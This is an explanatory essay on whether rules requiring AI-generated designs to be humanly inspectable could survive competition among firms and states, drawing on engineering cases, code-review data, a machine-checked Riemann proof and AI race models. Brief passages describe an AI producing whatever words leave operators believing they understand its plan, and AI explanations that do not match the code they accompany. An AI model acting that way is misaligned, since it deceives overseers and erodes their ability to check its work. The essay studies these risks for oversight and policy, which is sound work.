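# Whether limits on AI design generators can survive competition among firms and states

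## What an inspectable-design rule would require

An AI design generator is an AI system that produces designs for things people then build or run, such as chips, mechanical parts or programs. Some of these designs work well, but engineers cannot explain why. An inspectable-design rule would require a generator to output only designs that qualified reviewers can understand and check, which usually means designs made from known parts and methods. No jurisdiction has adopted such a rule. It could demand several quite different things, and its exact demands would partly determine whether it could last once firms and states stood to gain by dropping it.

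*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Engineer, a design generator built at Zhejiang University, designs a floating foundation for an offshore wind turbine. A large language model turns written requirements (the owner's wishes, the sea conditions, the applicable codes) into a specification. Optimisation software then works out where the structure needs material, scales the resulting skeleton up to full size, and adjusts each member's dimensions while a simulator applies wind and waves. When a simulation fails, the system diagnoses the error and tries again. A scoring module called the Automated Reviewer grades every candidate on capacity, steel per megawatt, unit cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, and the search stops only when a candidate scores at least 85 out of 100 overall with no single score under 60.

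The winning design scored 91. It uses 8.1% less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, a 20-megawatt foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The design also passed a concept-stage review by the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures.

### The hazard

None of the five scores measures harm to people. The system does check strength, platform motion and mooring tension against engineering limits, which protects crews indirectly. But if the lightest shape left a maintenance worker no safe place to step across from a boat in a swell, no score would drop. Nothing suggests that this foundation has such a fault, but the scores would not steer the search away from one. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a piece of fiction that sets out principles for building a deliberately limited AI, explains why searching harder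 makes this worse. A search for the very best solution tends to end at an extreme one, and pushing one quality to an extreme also changes other qualities that happen to vary with it.

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an online essay, describes an extreme case in which someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and the builder posts the plans online before anyone notices that the device can easily be converted into a bomb. The model's answer would have revealed this if anyone had asked. The essay concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions, because AI is most valuable on problems where people do not know what to ask.

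One reader of the essay pointed out that building a bomb takes materials as well as a design. Another suspected that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people came to understand how accidents happen, and saw no reason for the trend to stop. The second objection is a good one, and it also provides the best argument for familiar designs. People learn how a kind of machine fails by building and running many of them, and what they learn applies to a new machine only as far as it resembles the earlier ones. A reviewer looking at a standard part does not have to think of every question, because people have already learned to ask many of them from earlier failures.

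Reviewers lose their usual aids when a design is unfamiliar. Spektrum's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors and that nobody understands why it works. According to *Academia x Industry* (2026), chip reviewers normally trace the designer's reasoning, compare the circuit with known layouts and draw on years of experience recognising patterns, but these methods all fail when a correct design follows no recognisable pattern.

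*Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, holds that AI-generated designs need the same validation as conventional ones, and that NASA's existing verification and testing practices are enough. This is plausible where engineers know what to test for and have a good theory connecting the tests to everything they did not test. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) illustrates the lack of such a theory with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows nothing about how the program will handle any other pair of numbers, since the only available account of the program is the table itself. People trust a pocket calculator because they have a compact theory of how it multiplies, and the tests support that theory.

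Some strange designs resemble Worden's table more than others. An odd-looking steel frame still obeys ordinary mechanics, so software can predict its stresses. A circuit or program whose behaviour has no short description is much closer to the table, and for such designs the workshop's confidence in ordinary testing looks misplaced.

### Forms the rule could take

The simplest version is a list of permitted components and methods. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) contains something close to a working model of such a list, although its purpose was to tell invention from imitation. Language-model agents and human experts broke down human-made algorithms into modules, each with a set of known choices, to map the design space, the set of all designs under consideration. The researchers then placed AI-designed algorithms on the map. They added new choices that fitted an existing module and labelled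 methods that the modules could not express "out of space". A regulator could use almost the same procedure, accepting what is already on the map, sending new choices to a reviewer and refusing the rest.

A rule that lists what is allowed can exclude dangers that a list of forbidden things would miss. *Conservative concept*, a reference page on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives the example of an AI that is shown a burrito poisoned with botulinum, labelled as bad. The AI may learn to avoid botulinum and still use ricin. The page proposes drawing a narrow boundary around approved examples instead, and flagging any unconventional step for a person to check. It also notes that a strong enough search may still find a dangerous case inside the boundary. In engineering, the obvious example is a frame made entirely of standard beams but arranged unlike anything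 built before.

A limit on size or complexity, such as a cap on the number of parts or lines of code, would be easier to administer. Worden's rationale is that a more complex device needs a more complex theory, which needs more testing before anyone should believe it. But the number of parts is a crude measure of how hard a design is to understand. A bridge of a thousand identical bays is easier to follow than fifty lines of clever code. A developer can also split one large design into several small ones that each pass.

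Requiring that a reviewer be able to explain what each part does comes closest to the purpose of the rule. But somebody has to write the explanation, and the easiest way to get one is from the generator. Worden asked several online AI services to write a program that computes the area of a circle from the points where it crosses the axes, and to explain why the program was right. Most of the programs were correct, but some of the explanations did not match the programs. The dath ilan text describes a worse case, in which a system whose plan is beyond human understanding produces whatever words will leave its operators in a state that counts as "understanding". A reviewer would need some way to test an explanation, for example by using it to predict what will happen if a given part is removed and then simulating the removal.

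The last possibility removes the need for people to read the design. Worden's "Engineer AI" would produce each device with a theory of it and a proof that it has certain safety properties, and ordinary non-AI software would check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can keep rejecting bad proofs until a good one arrives, however the generator works inside. Machine-checked proofs would let through many designs that no person could follow, which makes them attractive to anyone worried about lost performance. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. If nobody specified that the fusion generator must not be convertible into a bomb, the proof won't rule that out. People still have to read the list of properties, and they can fail to ask the same question there. Worden accepts part of this, since the proofs would rest on a model of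 the world that includes how people behave, and building such a model is an unsolved research problem.

### Where the rule can apply

The wind-turbine project has checks at two points and will need them at a third. The first check, the Automated Reviewer, is built into the generator. For the second, the China Classification Society examined the design file (the drawings and calculations), and its panel sent three rounds of questions before approving the concept. The third, inspection of the product during and after fabrication, is still to come.

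A rule built into the generator covers every design it produces, including those that nobody submits to a regulator. It is also the only kind of rule that would have helped with the garage fusion plans, which were online before any inspector could have seen a device. But it requires giving the regulator access to the developer's software, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another generator.

Outside reviewers can apply a rule to the design file without knowing what produced it. Good records help them a great deal. Yu and colleagues' system logs every step, which let the panel trace each doubtful figure to the computation behind it. Reviewing the file still leaves a gap, because a builder may depart from it.

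An inspector of the finished product can catch such departures. A state can also turn away products that fail its standard, wherever their makers are based, which is called a market access condition. But an inspector cannot determine the reason for a part by examining the steel or silicon, so an inspectable-design rule that applied only to products would still have to require the design file along with them. For software, the file is more or less the product, so there is almost no distinction between inspecting one and inspecting the other.

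### Who has proposed such limits

The best-known related proposal restricts what a generator can represent, without restricting its designs. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a system trained purely on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, with tools for checking that it isn't internally representing anything else. Hubinger cites "Thoughts on Human Models", by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, for the case against letting such a system model people. The main attraction is that a system without a detailed model of human behaviour is less able to deceive anyone, but it could still design a chip that no engineer can understand.

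The dath ilan text limits the solutions themselves. It tells builders to solve a problem with an ordinary banana if an ordinary banana will do, and to prefer solutions with short descriptions in the operators' own concepts. The burrito page and Worden's Engineer AI take a similar approach. Engineering researchers have mostly asked for less. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), which introduces a test of language models on engineering design, says that qualified human experts must assess any AI-generated design before its use in a safety-critical setting, but it doesn't restrict what the model may propose.

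Very little of this writing addresses whether the limits would last. Hubinger comes closest, in a few paragraphs on whether STEM AI could compete with unrestricted systems. Confining the system to science might make it far less widely useful, but advances in fields such as protein folding or nanotechnology might be more valuable than anything the unrestricted systems could offer. Hubinger compares usefulness but doesn't ask what a developer would do on seeing a rival drop the restriction. In a paragraph on the politics, Worden says that governments would have to set safety criteria and require certification, and that the hard parts would be coordinating between countries and dealing with rogue states. Worden is encouraged by taxation, which shows that many governments can exert some control over large companies. Taxation is an awkward precedent, though, because companies readily move their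 profits to low-tax countries.

### How the rule could fail

A firm can avoid an inspectable-design rule by moving its activity to a weaker jurisdiction, meaning a state or agency with looser rules or looser enforcement. For example, a company whose turbine foundation fails review in one country might move its design office to another that requires only a strength calculation. A rule can also fail through waivers, which officially exempt one applicant from a rule that still binds everyone else. A regulator might let a single chip maker sell an unexplained layout because an important contract is about to lapse. Or the rule can loosen gradually for everyone. A cap of 10,000 parts might rise to 20,000 and then 50,000, with each increase justified by the years without incident under the previous limit.

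Loosening a rule, or how officials apply it, erodes the rule only if no equivalent safeguard is added. A regulator who adds a new alloy to the permitted list after years of test results has relaxed the rule without eroding it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives a reason to expect some sensible relaxation. It describes human review of every AI contribution as a conservative response, but says that different pieces of engineering work need different kinds of assurance, and that human judgement is only one of them. Officials can also erode a rule without changing its text, for instance by giving the same number of reviewers ten times as many designs to read.

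The hard cases depend on what counts as "equivalent". Yu and colleagues suggest that their generator can now explore thousands of new candidates at negligible extra cost, relying on the Automated Reviewer for routine decisions, because its score has faithfully predicted a certifier's judgement. They do not propose that a regulator accept the score in place of the panel, and on the existing evidence doing so would weaken the check. That evidence consists of one successful submission and a comparison across 11 existing projects, in which the automated scores and a separate scoring against the certifiers' rules had a rank correlation of 0.717 (1 would mean identical rankings). The one design submitted to the panel had scored 91, but it still faced three rounds of questions and needed refinements before it passed.

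## What inspectability costs in performance

A firm gains by dropping an inspectable-design rule only if the rule puts it at a disadvantage. The performance penalty measures that disadvantage as the percentage by which the best inspectable design falls short of the best design of any kind. If the best filter that an engineer can explain passes a band 40 megahertz wide, and the best filter of any shape passes one 50 megahertz wide, the penalty is 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

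Published comparisons rarely measure how much performance is lost by requiring inspectable designs. They usually compare an AI's design with one made by people who had less time and made fewer attempts. A fair test would also have the same AI search among inspectable designs. In the case of the floating turbine foundation, the certifier's panel could follow the design, so the saving in steel was available without giving up inspection, though it could be mistaken for a benefit of abandoning human methods.

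### Radio-frequency chips

Wireless chips contain small metal structures that filter, split or combine signals. Engineers describe such a structure by its scattering parameters, which give how much of a signal entering at one port comes out at each of the others at each frequency. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, designers typically start from a known arrangement of elements. They then adjust it through slow parameter sweeps, improvised optimisation or experience until it has the scattering parameters they need.

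Sengupta's group starts from the wanted behaviour and works backwards to a shape, a method known as inverse design. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, December 2024) applies it to structures with several ports and to whole integrated circuits. The engineer writes down the target scattering parameters, and the program treats the available area as a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or bare. Simulating the electromagnetic field of even one pattern is slow, so the researchers simulate many patterns in advance and train a neural network to predict the scattering parameters directly from the pattern. A search algorithm can then try a huge number of patterns, keep those whose predicted parameters are closest to the target, and vary them. The engineers run a full simulation of the best pattern, have it made and measure it.

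A grid of only ten squares by ten allows about 10³⁰ patterns, and hardly any of them look like a textbook part. According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, the resulting layouts "defy intuition but outperform traditional chips", though the announcement gives no percentage. The group's *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) reports an amplifier that works over a wide band, from 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz, or 45% of its centre frequency. To measure how much performance is lost by keeping to standard templates, someone would have to design a second amplifier from them for the same band and manufacturing process, using as much computing.

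Later work has made the method faster and spread it to other groups, but it hasn't settled the size of the penalty. In 2025 a US public-private consortium announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a Princeton-led team, with the chip-design firms Keysight and Cadence among its partners. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes a generator that produces candidates in seconds. The researchers built two designs, one of which replaced a hairpin filter, a standard type made of U-shaped strips. To meet the same specification, the hairpin filter would have needed gaps between the strips narrower than the fabrication rules allowed, though another familiar type of filter might have worked. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports an inverse-designed,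 3D-printed power splitter that performed as intended in measurements at 10 gigahertz.

Some of these projects set out to beat the record, which makes their comparisons hard to use. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes three electromagnetic surfaces designed to surpass published figures, including one whose bandwidth was raised to 54%. The designers of the earlier surfaces may have cared more about cost or thickness.

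The performance penalty for these structures is probably well above zero, since templates exclude almost every possible pattern and people who search the rest keep reporting better results. Nobody has reliably measured it. Using a design that nobody understands is somewhat less worrying here, though, because passive metal structures obey well-understood equations, and an engineer with the right instruments can measure their behaviour at every port across the whole band without knowing why the shape works.

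### A readable rule in Google's data centres

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), a white paper from Google DeepMind, provides contrary evidence. It describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the better ones go back into the models' prompts as examples.

Google used the system to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory but still has idle processors cannot take another job, so the processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve produced a rule a few lines long for choosing among the machines able to run a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

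−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and reach 2 only when c equals m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with more room.

For a job that needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 16 processors and 10 gigabytes free scores about −4.6. The second machine's score is rightly worse, because the job would leave it with 12 free processors but only 2 gigabytes of memory for other work. A reviewer can calculate these scores by hand and predict how the rule will score a machine it hasn't been tested on.

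Google tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads, checked it on recent data it had not been tuned to, and then put it on every machine. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), had been in production for over a year by May 2025. According to the white paper, the engineers preferred the readable rule to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error, because the rule performed better. It was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, and the engineers considered these qualities essential in a system that must not fail.

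Compared with the alternative Google considered, then, the readable rule loses no performance. But this is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no score for the neural network, so a better opaque scheduler may exist. Even then, the loss would be small in percentage terms. If an opaque scheduler could recover 1.0% instead of 0.7%, keeping the readable rule would give up about 0.3% of the fleet's useful work, though that is a lot of machines at Google's scale.

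Other results in the white paper show that the penalty depends on which form of the rule a regulator picks. AlphaEvolve found methods for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication that use between 1.3% and 4.5% fewer individual multiplications than earlier methods, depending on the size. A list of permitted methods frozen just before that discovery would have ruled out these improvements, but a requirement that reviewers be able to check the method would not have, since anyone can confirm such a method with exact algebra.

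The gap is wider for FlashAttention, code that computes a central step in most large language models. AlphaEvolve sped it up by 32% by editing the intermediate code that a compiler produces, which is meant for debugging and not for people to edit. A rule against editing such code would have meant a penalty of about 24%, if the speed-up means 1.32 times the old speed. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, so the penalty is again zero under a rule that requires only an expert check.

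AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. It wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, and the chip's designers validated it. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses, says AlphaEvolve sped up the design of the next chips through more efficient circuits. But according to the white paper, Google's ordinary design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

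### Code that reviewers stopped reading

Most AI-written programs are in languages that people can read, but the time to read them is scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway.

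Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. On the researchers' cautious estimate, adopting and using AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold rise. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI. Developers do not seem to have padded the count, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

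Total volume rose 3.1 times while the pool of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

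These figures imply a rough penalty in speed of output, not in how well the programs run. If the company had still required written comments on 39% of changes, and its reviewers had commented on no more changes than they actually did, it could have handled only 21/39 of the volume, a loss of 46%. Under the weaker standard that a person at least look at the change, the loss is 1 − 68/89, or 24%. Both figures are better read as upper estimates, because they assume that the company could not have moved people from writing to reviewing, which it surely could have done to some extent. However, the later changes were larger, so a careful review of each would have taken longer.

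It is unclear what the company lost by reading less. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages, code that will be hard to maintain, and defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was an enthusiastic adopter with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its output probably rose more than most firms' would.

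### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI. There was a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge published the proof as source code for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It had 175,187 files and about 17.5 million lines, which would take a person about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleeping.

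Computers checked it in a day. Shortly before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, had warned that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, goes through the four tests that the Lean community applied:

- Someone had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem. Alpöge had used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had examined many times.
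- The whole thing had to compile, which took about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people managed it.
- A cheat could have changed a definition or slipped in an extra assumption somewhere in 17 million lines. The community wrote out the theorem afresh in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the proof matched it.
- Lean itself could have a bug, and it had once had one serious enough to matter. Checkers therefore ran the exported proof through several kernels, the small programs that verify each step, written by different people.

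One of those kernels took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to accept the full proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

People still wanted a version they could read, and trimming the original helped little. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the original files contained any comments, and that a first attempt to delete unused code removed about 8% at most and left a version that would not compile. The Lean community later trimmed about a fifth, according to Dehaye (2026) in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. Then on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, both proving exactly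 the same theorems. The compact edition passed every machine check. Jay reports that the original proof took 21 hours to build on a powerful cloud machine, while the new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer.

A correct proof fully performs its function, so the readable version has no performance penalty. It came five days late, took an unknown amount of computing, and is about four times as long as the compact version. Hardly anyone values proofs for being short, but by that measure the penalty for readability would be 75%.

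A shorter text is not yet a proof that people understand. Rubinstein has been using several AI systems to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proved none of them outright. Dehaye, who once worked on related mathematics, does not find the new version elegant, and reported that more than 2,000 further edits had left its length almost unchanged.

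Readability may often be missing simply because nobody asked for it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on a mathematicians' social network, quotes a complaint that most of them, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. One reader asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it. The complaint's writer also asked why OpenAI had not done the same.

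Engineers can use this arrangement only where they have an equivalent of Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it, but nobody has such a statement for a bridge or a power plant.

### Where the penalty is large, and whether it grows

Much of the difference between these cases seems to come from the language or format a generator writes in. People invented programming languages, Verilog and Lean so that they could read and write designs, and a generator that uses one of them starts with named parts. Its output may be far too long or badly organised, but another pass can often fix that. A grid of metal squares has no named parts. Its performance depends on the whole pattern, and there may be no shorter description for a second pass to find. Making a design inspectable is therefore likely to reduce performance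 very little for many programs and proofs, and more for structures whose behaviour depends on a complicated field, although the radio-frequency work only loosely supports the claim about those structures.

Limiting how a generator searches can reduce performance more than limiting what it delivers. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, an investor's summary of an interview with a DeepMind research leader, attributes AlphaEvolve's breakthrough to the removal of human-provided templates, which let it search whole algorithms. The white paper supports this for matrix multiplication, where results were clearly worse when the researchers let the system change only one part of the program. But the wider search still produced code. A regulator who let the generator search freely but required an answer that reviewers could follow would give up less performance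 than one who fixed the list of methods in advance.

The evidence on whether the performance penalty grows as AI improves is thin and mixed. Unedited output has become enormous. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 13 million lines of Lean for a proof of Fermat's last theorem, most of it machine-written and not yet fit for Mathlib, and the Riemann proof three months later ran to 17 million. But these are different theorems, so the lengths aren't directly comparable, and the same kind of AI that wrote the Riemann proof also helped cut it to 76,000 lines. Better models produce more that needs explaining, but they are also better at explaining it. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give successive versions of one generator the same task, with and without a restriction to inspectable designs, and see whether the performance gap widens.

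The loss from requiring human reading is the only part that is visibly growing. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, though few developers were still working without AI by then and the estimates are imprecise. Output rose mainly because developers used the tools more, and reviewers' capacity did not keep up. If volume at that company doubled again while reviewers commented on the same number of changes, the loss from keeping the old standard would rise from 46% to 73%. AI reviewers might do enough of the work to prevent this, but researchers have only begun to test how good they are.

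## Why competition pushes firms and states to leave the rule

A firm may be content to sell inspectable designs as long as its rivals do the same, but it cannot count on them to do so. A simple game with two firms and invented profits shows how a rule that both firms like can still collapse.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar chips, and each decides every year whether to comply with an inspectable-design rule. If both comply, each earns 10. If one leaves the rule, its better chips take customers from the other, so the leaver earns 14 and the complying firm 5. If both leave, neither has an edge, and both pay for failures that reviewers would have caught, so each earns 7. One firm's profits are then:

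| | Rival complies | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 10 | 5 |
| **Firm leaves** | 14 | 7 |

Each firm earns more by leaving the rule, whatever its rival does. If the rival stays, leaving earns the firm 14 instead of 10, and if the rival leaves, it earns 7 instead of 5. Both firms therefore leave and earn 7 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they would have earned by staying. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless or thinks the rule is bad.

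The 14 depends on how much performance a firm gives up by using an inspectable design. If the best inspectable design is about as good as any other, as Google's readable scheduling rule seems to be, a firm that leaves the rule wins few customers and so has little reason to leave.

Real firms compete again each year, which can make complying more attractive. Suppose each firm complies as long as the other does, and leaves the rule for good after the first breach. Let w be the weight a firm gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. Complying forever is worth 10/(1 − w). Leaving now is worth 14 + 7w/(1 − w), because the firm earns 14 this year and 7 in each later year. Complying is at least as good as leaving when w is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

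Most firms would put w at about 0.9 if they were sure the contest would continue next year, and at that weight the threat of retaliation could deter them. If a firm instead sees a 40% chance that this year's winner will take the market for good, its w drops to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the threat no longer deters it. Slow detection also weakens the threat. At a weight of 0.9 a year, a firm gains from a breach that stays hidden for more than about five years. Even when w is high enough, firms may not comply, because two firms that expect each other to break the rule will both keep breaking it.

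A regulator can change the profits directly by fining firms that leave the rule. A firm gains 4 by leaving if its rival complies and 2 if its rival has already left, so complying is always best once the expected sanction exceeds 4. The expected sanction is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so the fine must exceed 40 if that chance is 10%, but only 8 if it is 50%. A fine of 40 is nearly three times what the leaver earned that year, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying it, so a regulator may get further by improving detection than by announcing larger fines. If the expected sanction is between 2 and 4, each firm wants to leave when the other complies and to comply when the other leaves, so one firm will probably comply while the other leaves.

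### Races to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of this problem for AI. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

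Take the case where no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds the same small amount of disaster risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance at

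s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team sets s at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet toward this result, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until no team gains by trimming further. Tolerating one exception after another could erode an inspectable-design rule in the same way. When μ is high, skill decides the race and skipping precautions helps little. A firm is in roughly this position if its inspectable designs perform almost as well as any others.

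*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. In the model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen development to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

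The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model itself shows how far racing departs from the common rule, and why. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.0025. A racing lab demands a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. Adding competitors makes the race faster and more dangerous, with two labs taking about 28 months and four taking less than 15.

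One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If a single lab drops to the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, because each still gains by beating the other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the common rule would bring. The restrained lab has also reduced its own chance of winning the prize and would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowing from voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026, which lets each lab choose its own speed.

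These labs choose a speed, though, whereas an inspectable-design rule restricts what a generator may deliver. A lab could obey such a rule without slowing down, so neither the 18 nor the 69 is an estimate of how long the rule would last. The reasoning about incentives applies better to this rule than the numbers do. A firm that leaves the rule keeps all of the extra sales but bears only part of the extra harm, and how large a part depends on the product. The catastrophe Gan describes ruins every lab, whichever one causes it, whereas the harm from a collapsed bridge falls mainly on the people crossing it and, if the courts work, on the firm that built it.

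The labs in Gan's model also fix their speed in advance and can't react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

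The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and permanent pacing can't hold. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, for example, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, either pattern can persist, and both firms may be stuck in a race that neither wants, because a firm that slows down alone only loses its lead. The threat to race forever after any breach can then keep both firms pacing, provided that each does better under pacing than under racing. The same threat sustains compliance in the two-firm game when w is at least 4/7.

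Firms therefore hold back out of self-interest only when the danger threatens the firms themselves. Fudenberg and Koh count lost profits but not harm to everyone else. An odd-looking filter in a phone threatens nobody's profits, so fear won't make its maker follow the rule, though breaking the rule would matter little in that case. The worrying designs are those that could injure many people at small cost to the maker.

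Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. If g is ½ and the delay is one year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside firms to shorten it.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two bitter enemies with μ = 1 run a 50% risk of disaster when nobody knows anyone's skill, and a 67% risk when everyone knows everyone's. The models disagree because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns its lead is narrow has a reason to cut precautions, and no rival can punish it afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, but only against what they see. Firms that release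 products year after year are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, which favours openness, while competition for a single huge contract is closer to Armstrong's.

### People in a laboratory race

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 online participants completed a game in which pairs of players acted as competing companies. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, while a single round earned at most 2.4. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the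 share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules made an occasional Unsafe choice very tempting, because the player who chose Unsafe more often won. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race was enough to win the prize, and the risk of losing it was 10% even in the most dangerous group.

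The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe as often as those facing 60%. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10%, which did differ from the other two. Most of the paper's analyses point to more Unsafe play in that group, although the paper reports the reverse in one caption.

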